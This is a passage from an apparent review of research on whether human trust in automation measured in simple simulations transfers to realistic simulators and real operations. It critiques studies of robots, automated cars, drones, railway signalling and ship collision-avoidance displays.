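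Watching a video instead of taking part had opposite effects in the two tasks. People who watched a video of the real robot on the path rated its competence at 5.05, compared with 4.65 among those who followed it themselves. In the picture task, across the real and simulated environments, people who took part gave higher ratings (5.56) than those who watched a video (5.20). A researcher therefore could not correct video ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

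Some of the differences may come from how participants were recruited. The people who met the real robot answered flyers or heard about the study by word of mouth, while everyone else came from an online recruitment service. The two groups who watched videos both came from that service, so comparing them is fairer. On the path task, the published averages imply that these two groups rated the robot's ability to read people at about 2.35 when it was real and 2.53 when it was simulated. The gap was more than twice as large between the groups who did the task themselves, who rated the real robot 2.11 and the simulated one 2.60. Different recruitment could explain part of the larger gap, and so could the experience of walking beside a physical robot.

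The experiment did not measure trust directly, although beliefs about competence contribute to it. The robot also worked the same way in every condition, so the results compare how high people's ratings were but do not show whether a failure would affect people equally in both settings.

In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) measured trust in a robot that guided 30 people around a small gallery with five paintings. Ten met the real robot, ten met it through a virtual-reality headset, and ten used a gamepad to move through the gallery on a screen. Average trust was 84 out of 100 for the real robot, 82 for the screen version and 79 in virtual reality. The differences were not significant, and Plomin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of simulation are suitable for studying such a robot.

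This conclusion is too strong for a study with ten people per group. The researchers calculated that their test of the trust scores had a power of only 15.5%. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust that runs from about 4 points lower for the real robot than for virtual reality to 14 points higher. The questionnaire was also less consistent than usual, and the researchers set its results aside in their discussion.

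The researchers relied more on how close people stood to the robot, which they treated as a sign of trust. At the first painting, people using the screen stood 0.87 metres farther away than people with the real robot. By the fifth, the difference was 0.12 metres. People in virtual reality stood at nearly the same distance as the real-robot group at every painting, to within about 0.1 metres, but they had followed the robot from 0.24 metres farther away on the walk to the first painting.

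The shrinking gap probably has little to do with trust. Six of the ten people in the screen group had never used a gamepad, and two participants said they stayed back to keep both the painting and the robot in view. The same distance can evidently mean different things in different media. The practical lesson is to give participants enough time with the controls before measuring anything.

### Cars with consequences, and cars on a track

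*Simulations and Self-Driving Cars* (2018) compared ordinary simulated driving with simulated driving that had real-life consequences. The experimenters divided 121 people among six conditions in a self-driving car simulator and told them that they could take control at any time. People were significantly less trusting when there were real consequences (*p* = 0.014). Since no one rode in a real car, the experiment tests only one feature of real driving, having something to lose. The p-value is good evidence that stakes affect trust, but it does not measure the size of the effect.

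In *The first impression counts*, Hartwich, Witzlack and colleagues (2019) gave twenty drivers aged 25 to 45 and twenty aged 65 to 85 two automated drives in a simulator. The drivers' trust was slightly positive beforehand, rose after the first drive and then stayed steady. The younger group later rode in a real automated test vehicle on a track, and neither their trust nor their acceptance fell.

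This result is encouraging for anyone who uses a simulator to introduce drivers to automation. It is weaker evidence that a simulator and a real car produce the same trust, because everyone used the simulator first and may have carried a favourable impression over to the track. With 20 people, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so a modest fall in trust could have gone unnoticed. A test track also has fewer hazards than a public road.

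Trust also seems to rise after a first drive on real roads. In *An On-Road Study of Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, ten people tried a system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, and trust scores rose for most of them. The two studies used different systems and different people, so only the direction of the change can be compared.

### When a stand-in task changes the answer

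A simulation can reproduce every picture and recommendation and still give people a different task from the real job. For example, experimenters often test an AI's explanations by asking people to predict what the AI will decide. In real use, people make their own decision and can ignore the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared the two tasks in separate online experiments.

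Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answer with four similar plates for half the meals, and with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half. In the stand-in task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and judged the fat content themselves.

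| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, stand-in task (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust, decision task (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred, stand-in task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred, decision task | 37% | 63% |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed, so the stand-in task lacked even relative validity for trust. Trust also predicted performance poorly in the decision task, where people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients but corrected more of its errors when it showed similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

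They suggest that the stand-in task forced people to study the explanations, so people favoured the kind that took less thought, while people making their own decisions could skip the explanations. A smaller study is consistent with this. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which also makes people attend to explanations, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as people had in the stand-in task.

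The "actual" decision was artificial too, since nobody's diet depended on it. Another 18 people judged the meals without AI and got only 46% right, slightly worse than guessing, so the set may have contained unusually misleading meals. People who saw explanations got 74% right, and accepting every recommendation would have given 75%. The reversal still matters for research on transparency because the two tasks looked almost the same and ran on the same website, so greater visual realism would not have revealed the problem.

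Researchers still often use stand-ins of several kinds. Raees and Papangelis found that about a third of the experiments in their 2026 review used a simulated AI instead of a working one. They also warn against depending on online workers when the intended users are specialists. Some researchers now replace the participants too. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement* (2026) tested whether language models acting as users would choose to use an AI's answer as often as people had in an earlier experiment, across different answer wordings and question subjects.

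Some models could rank the conditions even though they accepted, or rejected, the answer in nearly every case. Such a model might help researchers choose which conditions to test on people, but its rates of reliance would be useless as estimates. Among the models that chose between options A and B, even the most accurate misjudged the differences between subjects by 8.3 percentage points. That error would be larger than the effect if an experimenter were looking for an effect of 5 points.

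### Risk

Researchers have proposed at least five reasons why people might treat real automation differently from simulated automation: risk, expertise, length of exposure, workload and the option to use the automation only partly. They have tested risk most directly. They have shown that workload can differ between simulated and real settings, but not that this difference changes reliance. The evidence on the other three is mostly indirect.

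A factor that changes everyone's trust by the same amount does not necessarily invalidate a simple experiment. If danger lowers reliance by 20 points with each of two displays, the better display in the simulation is still the better one at work. The ranking could change only if danger affects the two displays differently, perhaps because people read explanations more carefully when an error could hurt them. Experiments on risk have mostly measured the overall change.

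Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You*, had 40 people drive in a simulator whose automation let them watch online videos but might need them to take over. The first drive was in sunshine. The second was in heavy rain with poor visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the experimenters said that half the participants' payment depended on how well they drove. (Everyone received the full amount.)

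Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7 on the riskier drive. Drivers took control an average of 3.3 times, compared with 1.3, and the time they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%. Trust and behaviour therefore changed together, which does not always happen in this field.

But rain, swerving and money all changed at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The swerves are a particular problem because they are evidence that the automation performs worse, which is a reason to trust the car less even if nothing is at stake. Everyone also did the safe drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order worked against their hypothesis, since trust usually grows with use. That is plausible, but a smooth first drive may also have made the later swerves more alarming.

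On a third drive, the car swerved strongly into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Trust fell by 31% when this happened early in the drive and 35% when it happened late, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the early-failure group, trust began to recover within 10 seconds of the second failure, and drivers' attention to the road soon returned to its earlier level. The operators in Lee and Moray's milk plant experiments, by contrast, never fully regained their earlier trust. Drivers who could have died in the swerve might also recover trust more slowly, but it would be unethical to test this.

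Earlier results on risk are mixed. Ebinger and colleagues report that people relied less on a decision aid when wrong decisions had worse consequences, and took over more often in a desktop driving game when situations were more extreme. Another study found no drop in reliance on navigation advice in riskier situations. On balance, experiments with nothing at stake probably overstate how readily people trust and use automation of a given quality. But people may still trust automation at work at least as much overall as in experiments, because working systems usually fail much less often than experimental ones.

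### Expertise, and a study of railway signallers

Most participants in simple simulations are beginners at the task. *Understanding Is Key*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), shows what experienced operators do with automation they use every day. The system, Automated Route Setting (ARS), uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which late train should go first. Signallers watch it and step in when they think it will choose badly.

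The researchers made 24 observations of 21 signallers at four control centres. All were men with at least five years' experience of ARS. An observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes at a time. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading. Signallers doing the same job at the same time of day differed widely.

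The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also gave it higher ratings for feedback and overall trust. Ratings of its competence did not differ detectably. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical work, and that trust in such work may differ fundamentally from trust in the laboratory.

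The evidence does not support such a large contrast between the laboratory findings and those from the signallers. Laboratory experiments find an effect of reliability because they vary it. These signallers all used the same established system, so differences in its reliability could explain little of the variation between them. A laboratory experiment would also find no effect if every aid were 90% reliable. Even so, one of the reliability statements did separate the two groups.

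The comparison was also small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened often. With groups this small, a difference would have to be about 1.75 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. Testing 19 statements against three kinds of activity would produce about three significant results by chance, but the study reports nine, so some of the differences are probably real. It is hard to say which.

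Intervening less may improve a signaller's understanding of ARS as well as result from it, because a signaller who waits sees what ARS decides, while one who sets the route himself never learns what it would have done. A signaller's style of work can also change. Of the three signallers who happened to be observed twice, one behaved almost identically both times, another behaved differently when trains were disrupted, and the third intervened much more on one day than the other for no apparent reason.

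Balfe and colleagues list novice participants among the reasons why laboratory findings may not transfer, but they did not give beginners and signallers the same task, so expertise remains a proposed explanation. Driving research gives some reason to take it seriously. In Blaauw's comparison, experienced and inexperienced drivers differed more clearly in the simulator than in the real car. A beginner who finds simulated steering difficult might depend more on automation than she would on the road.

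Volunteers may differ from ordinary users in motive as well as skill. *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies* notes that advertising a study of autonomous driving may attract different people from advertising a driving simulator. Someone who came to try a self-driving car will probably leave the automation on, whether or not she trusts it. The article recommends mixed samples that include non-students, but it did not test the effect of the advertisement.

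### Exposure, workload and partial use

A laboratory session gives people minutes or hours with a system that a signaller may use for years. The robot and driving studies show that responses can change within a few trials, as people learn the controls or complete a first drive, but not what happens after years of uneventful use. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* comes closer to long-term use, with a simulator experiment and a road study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In the simulator, unexpected failures reduced trust over time, and drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. On the road, 15 new users drove the same route ten times over two months. Unlike the simulator drivers, they all received full training from the owner's manual, so the two studies differ in preparation as well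 as exposure.

Simple simulations often leave out work that a real operator has to do, but they can also add work. In the experiment by Tsoi and colleagues, people who walked behind the real robot rated their effort at 1.98 out of 7, while those who steered a figure with a keyboard rated it at 3.53. Czaban likewise found that people felt more stressed in a driving simulator than in a real car, although their bodily responses were similar. Competing work makes people less likely to notice automation failures, so a simulation that is busier than the real job may exaggerate how often operators miss them. The MATB, for example, keeps participants busy almost continuously, while signallers had free time for about a fifth of their shift. This exaggeration is still a guess, because researchers have not yet measured missed failures in matched real and simulated jobs with different workloads.

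The last proposed difference is that people can use real automation partly. Many experiments let people turn an aid on or off, or accept or reject its answer. Signallers can also disable ARS on one section of track or set a route before it acts. Only one of the 24 observations was of a signaller who had chosen not to use ARS at all, even though overall trust in it was neutral and three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted it. An experimenter who recorded only whether the system was on would have concluded that almost all the signallers relied on it, and would have missed most of the differences between them.

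None of these studies compared partial control with an on-off switch, so the effect of partial control on trust is unknown. However, partial control changes what counts as good use. Balfe and colleagues treat each intervention as disuse of the automation, but the signallers agreed that ARS performed well in normal running and poorly during disruption. A signaller who leaves ARS alone in normal running and overrules it during disruption may be relying on it appropriately.

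## How are findings carried into more realistic simulators, and which survive?

Researchers who want to repeat a desktop experiment in a training simulator usually have to rebuild it, because the simulator has its own software, tasks and displays. Its users are also often professionals with little time to spare. Any of these differences can weaken or hide an effect. If the effect does not appear, the added realism may have removed it, or the experiment may have failed to detect it. Whether the researchers can tell which happened depends largely on how they rebuilt the experiment.

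### Steps in a transfer

Before carrying a finding into a more realistic simulator, researchers should state the effect and its supposed cause. In the Australian vehicle task, for instance, a more transparent display led people to accept more good advice, supposedly because they could check the aid's figures against the map. A ship's display that gave only a confidence percentage might also count as "transparent", but it wouldn't let navigators make that kind of check. If it had no effect on them, that would be little evidence against the original result.

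Experimenters then rebuild the manipulation so that participants can experience it. About one in six people with a 70% reliable aid would see no errors in a mission with only five recommendations. People might also fail to recognise the errors they did see if the simulator never revealed the right answer. A manipulation check is therefore essential. Experimenters should ask about the manipulation, such as how many of the aid's alerts were false, because a question about trust would measure the outcome instead.

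At least one measure should stay the same between the desktop task and the simulator. Trust ratings tend to change more with reliability than behaviour does, so a team that used ratings on the desktop and time spent using the automation in the simulator might find a smaller effect in the simulator only because the measure changed.

Where possible, researchers should also vary the realism of the simulator and the type of participant separately. Suppose a less reliable aid cuts students' use of automation by 20 points in a desktop task, but cuts pilots' use by only 5 points in a cockpit simulator. The smaller drop could be due to the pilots' experience or to the cockpit simulator. If pilots' use also drops by about 5 points in the desktop task, their experience is the likelier explanation, but if it drops by 20, the simulator is likelier.

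The new experiment has to be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the original experiment found, because the original estimate may be inflated and many other events influence trust in a full mission. Most teams cannot recruit enough professionals for separate groups, but they can have each person use both versions or say in advance that they are looking only for a large effect.

### A reliability effect in the Army's drone simulator

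*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory looked for a dependable way to raise and lower drone operators' trust, in order to study later how fatigue affects that trust. Earlier experimenters had done this by varying an aid's reliability in desktop programs such as the MATB. The team could not install those tasks because of restrictions on the Army's simulator software, and they also wanted a realistic setting. So they built a new target-identification aid from functions already in the Universal Mission Simulator, which reproduces the operator's controls for the Shadow and Gray Eagle drones.

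Each of 22 qualified operators controlled a drone's camera during a 60-minute mission. The main job was to find an important target in a crowded civilian area. The aid sent alerts with the positions of enemy armoured personnel carriers, and the operator had to check each position and report whether a carrier was there before the alert disappeared. The aid was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11. All its errors were false alarms.

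Two trust questionnaires, including the checklist by Jian and colleagues, showed no detectable difference between the groups. Wilson and colleagues had expected an effect of *d* = 1.0 from earlier experiments with similar manipulations, and report one of less than 0.2. An approximate 95% confidence interval shows how little this settles. For groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the standard error of *d* is about

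SE = √[(*n*₁ + *n*₂)/(*n*₁*n*₂) + *d*²/(2(*n*₁ + *n*₂))]

With 11 people in each group and *d* = 0.2, the standard error is 0.43, so the 95% interval is 0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.43, or about −0.6 to 1.0. It includes zero, a moderate effect and, just barely, the effect the researchers expected. The table gives the chances of two outcomes for different true effects.

| True effect *d* | Chance of a significant result | Chance of observing 0.2 or less |
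|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 4% |

A result this small would be surprising if the true effect were 1.0, so the effect in this simulator was probably smaller than Wilson and colleagues had hoped. But if the true effect were 0.5, they would still observe 0.2 or less about a quarter of the time. The study therefore does not show whether the effect disappeared or only shrank by half. They had planned to test 34 operators, but the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted recruitment. That many would have given them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.0, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting 0.5. To narrow the interval to 0.3 either side of zero, they would have needed about 86 operators in each group.

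Apart from realism, there were other reasons to expect a smaller effect. One of the MATB experiments that Wilson and colleagues cite compared aids that caught 87.5% and 56.25% of failures, and two experiments with other tasks compared reliabilities of 100%, 80% and 60%. Wilson and colleagues' own aids were only 20 percentage points apart. Yang and colleagues did find a difference on the same checklist at these two levels of reliability, but their participants learned at once whether each recommendation was right. Wilson and colleagues' drone operators also had orders to verify every alert, so they had little opportunity to depend on the aid. The study recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions but does not report the results.

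The manipulation check is weak. Operators with the more accurate aid agreed more strongly that "the system analyzes problems consistently" (a difference of 0.91 points, *p* < 0.05) and that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain (1.36 points, *p* < 0.05). Both statements come from the longer of the two trust questionnaires, which showed no overall difference. Picking out single items makes a chance finding more likely, and the researchers used a one-tailed test for at least the first, which makes significance easier to reach. Asking operators directly about the number of false alerts would have been a better way to check whether they noticed the manipulation.

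For the checklist, the report gives *t*(20) = 3.0 with *p* = 0.77, but a *t* of 3.0 would give a *p* of about 0.007 and an effect of about 1.3 standard deviations. The decimal point is probably in the wrong place, because a *t* of 0.30 gives the printed *p* and an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations, which agrees with the researchers' conclusion. The report also gives the operators' average age as 35.6, although the two groups average 28.5 and 28.1.

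All the sessions took place in the evening, and most operators began at about 18:00, more than 12 hours after their duty day started. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues grouped the operators by how tired they said they were after the mission. Trust in the accurate aid exceeded trust in the less accurate one by 0.41 points among the least tired, 1.38 in the middle group and 5.02 among the most tired. The researchers suggest that fatigue made operators more sensitive to the aid's accuracy.

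Dividing 22 people by accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per cell on average, so one or two unusual operators could produce this pattern. The researchers also measured fatigue after the mission, when a poor aid might already have made some operators more tired. They write in the discussion that the experiment supports accuracy as a key influence on trust, but the main comparison better fits their statement in the abstract that the manipulation did not work without modification.

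### One faulty drone among four

Wilson's operators each had one aid, but a pilot who commands several drones has to judge how much to trust each one. If one performs badly, she may lose some trust in that drone alone (component-specific trust), or her distrust may spread to the others (system-wide trust, contagion or the pull-down effect).

The idea that one unreliable aid can lower trust in the others comes from simple simulations. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which Keller and Rice asked people at one university to fly a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges with automated aids. An unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one beside it. Because the unreliable aid was half of that system, later experimenters used four gauges and then eight. Distrust still spread,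 and false alarms spread it more than misses did.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern with written scenarios. They asked 94 people online to imagine an airline flight, and told some that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people trusted the masks less, and also the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens. Another 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and those whose car had a faulty low-fuel light also trusted its other devices less. The published tests average all five devices, including the failed one, so they exaggerate how far trust in the others fell. Rice and colleagues asked whether trained operators would respond the same way.

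Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues studied that question with fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides by project members Mator and Piper, describes the procedure. Each pilot sat in an immersive cockpit simulator and supervised four drones over six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the fault within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to attack a ground target and then rated her trust and workload.

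This design made the manipulation hard to overlook, and the researchers also asked pilots which drone had erred. They kept a behavioural measure, the choice of drone, alongside the ratings. They tested 13 pilots, some retired and some still serving, instead of the planned 16.

Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* that the faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. The pilots did distinguish between reliable and unreliable drones, and they found the faulty one more mentally demanding. In some scenarios, the team called some drones "Snake" and others "Lion" and suggested that the two types had different capabilities, to see whether this would keep distrust from spreading. The labels had no detectable effect, though there may have been little distrust to contain.

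Because the pilots responded to the faulty drone, the null result for their trust in the other drones is more informative than it would be if nothing had changed. But with only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest spread of distrust. If each pilot contributes one average difference in trust, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 standard deviations either way, and an effect must be at least about 0.85 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Lyons himself told Dolan that the finding needs replication in other samples and settings.

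The study also changed several things at once, using experienced pilots instead of students and online volunteers, drones instead of gauges, and a brief lag instead of wrong advice. A fault that soon corrects itself may be too mild to damage trust in anything else. The pilots could also see whether each drone was keeping formation, so they had less need to judge the other three by the faulty one. An experimenter could easily test this explanation by giving students the same four drones on a desktop screen. If the students' distrust did not spread either, the pilots' expertise would not be needed to explain the result.

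### A trust score that moved into a cockpit

Researchers carried one measure of trust, the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), from a simple task to a more realistic one. Participants rate their trust from 1 to 5 during the task, whenever that trust changes or a prompt appears. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, developed CONS to compare trust with behaviour at the same moment, which a questionnaire given afterwards does not allow.

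In the first test, 28 adults, five of whom had operated drones, searched a simulated Houston for tornado survivors and delivered supplies. They directed four or eight drones on a map while a program recommended flight paths. Every three minutes, the program switched between good recommendations and poor ones, whose paths might cross a no-fly zone or leave the search area. Participants could accept or reject a recommendation with or without reading it first.

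Participants were more likely to accept recommendations unread when their latest rating was higher. Hartzler and colleagues count this as support for the score, but the experiment produced only 23 such acceptances. Participants read about 81% of the sets of recommendations first. The researchers' statistical test also treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent. Trust in the first three minutes averaged 2.98 when the recommendations were good and 2.66 when they were poor.

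Two problems may have made the difference harder to detect. Each recommendation started from the drone's position when the program made it, so a participant who took time to respond sent the drone back along its route, even if the advice was good. Participants also often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them aloud. The ratings did not predict how well participants did in the missions.

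In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) then built the score into a tablet in an F-16 training simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 novices each flew four missions, directing four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. In each mission they had to decide whether each of five radar tracks was a real target or a decoy. The system gave each track a confidence score, and participants could check the data from individual aircraft. After each decision they learned whether they had been right.

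Average trust was 3.82 in the missions where the system was mostly or always accurate and 2.37 where it was mostly or always inaccurate. This gap of 1.45 points was more than four times the gap in the rescue task, which used the same five-point scale. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings made soon after feedback and averaged over whole missions. Still, accuracy clearly affected trust in the more realistic simulator too. The larger gap is understandable, because the cockpit system could be wrong about every track in a mission and participants found out each time. A realistic simulator can produce a larger effect than a simple one if it makes errors more obvious.

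The missions are less useful for studying first impressions. Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission anchored trust. But according to their text, missions that began well had three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, while missions that began badly had three bad followed by two good. The missions that began well therefore had more good recommendations overall. The printed mission schedule does not match this description, although the ratings fit the description better than they fit the schedule.

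The score was not significantly related to performance in the cockpit, just as it had not been in the rescue task. A conventional questionnaire given after each mission was, correlating at 0.41 with accuracy and 0.48 with compliance. Scielzo and Lin write in their discussion that both measures were related to performance, but their results contradict this. The questionnaire may have done better partly because participants filled it in after learning how their decisions had turned out.

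Scielzo and Lin tested pilots and novices in the same simulator, so they could have examined expertise separately from realism. They report that pilots had a greater general propensity to trust technology, but they do not compare how strongly the two groups' scores responded to accuracy. The pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so a difference between the groups might have come from age. Another measure did not transfer well to the simulator, because the metal shell interfered with the signal from a wristband that recorded bodily responses, and much of the data was lost.

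### Transparency on the ship's bridge

Researchers studying transparency in shipping began with navigators' work and only later designed displays to test, as Koen van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes. He reviewed 17 earlier articles, then observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they use to avoid collisions. He adapted a general model of information processing to the task and designed displays in workshops with five navigators. Studying navigators first makes the displays more likely to contain the information they need. An experimenter who copied a display from a student task could not assume that it contained this information.

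In the thesis's final experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations and the decisions of an automatic collision-avoidance system. The displays had four levels of transparency, and half the situations were more complex. Navigators had better situation awareness with more transparent displays and did not report more workload. Transparency also helped them comprehend the system's reasoning in both simple and complex traffic. But when the display showed that reasoning, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions.

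A more transparent display had made students faster in the Australian vehicle task, but this benefit did not carry over to the navigators. The two tasks differed in more than realism, however. The students chose between two plans, while the navigators interpreted a system's intentions and did not have to steer a ship. Better awareness might help a navigator reject a bad manoeuvre, but the experiment did not test this. A few extra seconds may not matter in open water, but van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying their results where time is short.

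*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) used a full-mission bridge simulator with working controls, radar and electronic charts. Seven final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea, supervised eight supposedly autonomous ships from a remote centre. When a ship asked for help, the student went to its bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre. The chart showed a suggested route with no explanation. An experienced navigator had prepared all the routes and, in four of the eight scenarios, had deliberately made them worse than necessary, though not dangerous.

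The students rated the system's trustworthiness at 58% on average, but their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 44%. One student gave 64% for trustworthiness and 16% for comfort. This is another sign that a trust rating can be a poor guide to whether someone would rely on a system for critical decisions. In one scenario, with two ships approaching from the right, students thought the system planned to pass ahead of both, when its route passed behind the first. All seven students wanted to fast-forward the situation to see how a manoeuvre would turn out, and four wanted to know which collision rules the system was applying.

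Because everyone used the same minimal display, the study could show what the students found unclear but not whether more transparency would help. Madsen and colleagues do not report how often the students followed the poorer routes, which would have been the most direct evidence of misuse.

Some of the students' requests reappear in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025), which added layers of labels, diagrams and simulations and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Navigators may do less of their own thinking even with a display they find helpful, so their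 preferences alone are not a good enough reason to choose it.

The latest work uses more experienced people and a simpler simulation. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) gave four experienced marine officers explanations that compare a collision-avoidance system's manoeuvre with an alternative. The system predicts the results of many possible changes of course and speed, gives each a penalty on objectives such as limiting collision risk, following the rules and keeping to the planned route, and chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. The explanation names the objective on which the chosen manoeuvre improves most over the alternative.

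Suppose the system gives a right turn a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 5 for leaving the route, and gives slowing down 9 and 1. It chooses the turn, because the total is 7 rather than 10. The display then shows that turning keeps the ships farther apart. It omits that slowing down has a lower penalty for leaving the route, because the method selects only objectives on which the system's choice is better. If the system weighed its objectives badly and made a poor choice, the display would still show a reason in favour of it. The officer can see both routes on the map and disagree, but such explanations might make her more inclined to accept advice in general, as transparency did in the vehicle task.

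The officers' responses suggest that the explanations helped them understand the system's objectives, especially when several ships were involved, but could also add to their workload. Jose and colleagues therefore propose showing explanations on request or only in some situations. A study of four officers can reveal that a display is confusing or burdensome, but it can't show how often the display would improve a decision. The simulation also gave the system perfect knowledge of other ships' positions, so the study couldn't test whether explanations would help an officer notice a sensor error.

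Studies in this line of work have found the benefit to understanding among professional navigators, but have left the benefit to decisions largely untested. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) used a simple ship-collision task to measure compliance with an imperfect aid. The bridge experiments could measure compliance too, by counting how often navigators accept the system's good and bad routes with each display.

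### From the cockpit back to the desktop

Research can also move from realistic simulators to simple tasks. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of looking for other information. It leads to omission errors, when people miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and to commission errors, when they follow wrong advice even though other instruments contradict it.

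In a 1998 study, 25 airline pilots flew a part-task cockpit simulator in which some of the automation failed. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no detectable difference. However, pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers had not controlled who felt accountable, so perhaps careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check.

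A desktop experiment was better suited to separating these explanations because students are easier to recruit and assign at random. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick first showed in 1999 that automation bias occurred in a simple flight task with 80 students. Students with an aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without one responded correctly to 97% of the same events. In 2000 they held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those students made fewer errors of both kinds.

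Accountability can therefore reduce automation bias, at least in students. The experimenters' instructions had no detectable effect on the pilots, but professional pilots may already feel accountable whatever an experimenter tells them, or 25 pilots may have been too few to show an effect. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots again, this time in two-person crews. The crews were still prone to automation bias, and neither training about it nor prompts to verify the automation had a detectable effect. The errors thus appeared in both the student experiments and the cockpit, which is better evidence of a general problem than either result alone, while the remedies have had less consistent results.

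### Human Readiness Levels

Developers can also follow a formal sequence of tests. ANSI/HFES 400, a standard that the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published in 2021, sets out nine Human Readiness Levels. These rate how ready a particular system is for people to use, and correspond to the Technology Readiness Levels that engineers use to rate the maturity of equipment. The table summarises the Human Readiness Levels.

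| Level | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identified basic principles of relevant human behaviour |
| 2 | Defined human-centred concepts and guidelines |
| 3 | Set requirements for human performance and interaction |
| 4 | Completed modelling, part-task tests and comparisons of design options |
| 5 | Evaluated prototypes in part-task simulations relevant to the mission |
| 6 | Demonstrated a mature design in a high-fidelity simulation or the actual environment |
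| 7 | Tested the design in its operational environment with representative users |
| 8 | Tested and approved the completed system in mission operations |
| 9 | Put the system into use and monitored how people perform with it |

Comparing the two scales can show when a system's engineering is more advanced than its human testing. For example, a collision-avoidance program might run reliably on real ships while its display has had only a part-task test. Its technology level would then be much higher than its human level, and its developers would know to do more human testing next.

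The levels apply to systems, so a general finding such as "reliability raises trust" has no level. Most desktop experiments help with levels 1 to 4. Level 6 requires studies in settings like those in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which reports three experiments on transparency with licensed crews in full-scope simulators of nuclear power plants.

Developers may also have to go back down the scale. If crews at level 6 keep accepting wrong advice, the full simulator may not show which feature of the display is causing the problem. Developers can then vary those features one at a time in a part-task experiment to find the cause, and return to the simulator with a revised design.

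## When can such research support a design rule?

A team at the second Human Readiness Level must write design guidelines before it has tested anything of its own, so it has to borrow them from earlier research. Lee and See ended their review with 16 pieces of advice for such teams and called the advice "tentative". They based some of it on experiments and inferred the rest from their model of trust or from research on how people trust each other. The table gives examples of both.

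| Advice | Basis in the review |
|---|---|
| Tell operators how reliable the automation is | Pilots who knew that a predictor display was only partly reliable divided their attention appropriately between it and the raw data |
| Train operators in how the situation affects the automation | Such training made air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids more appropriate |
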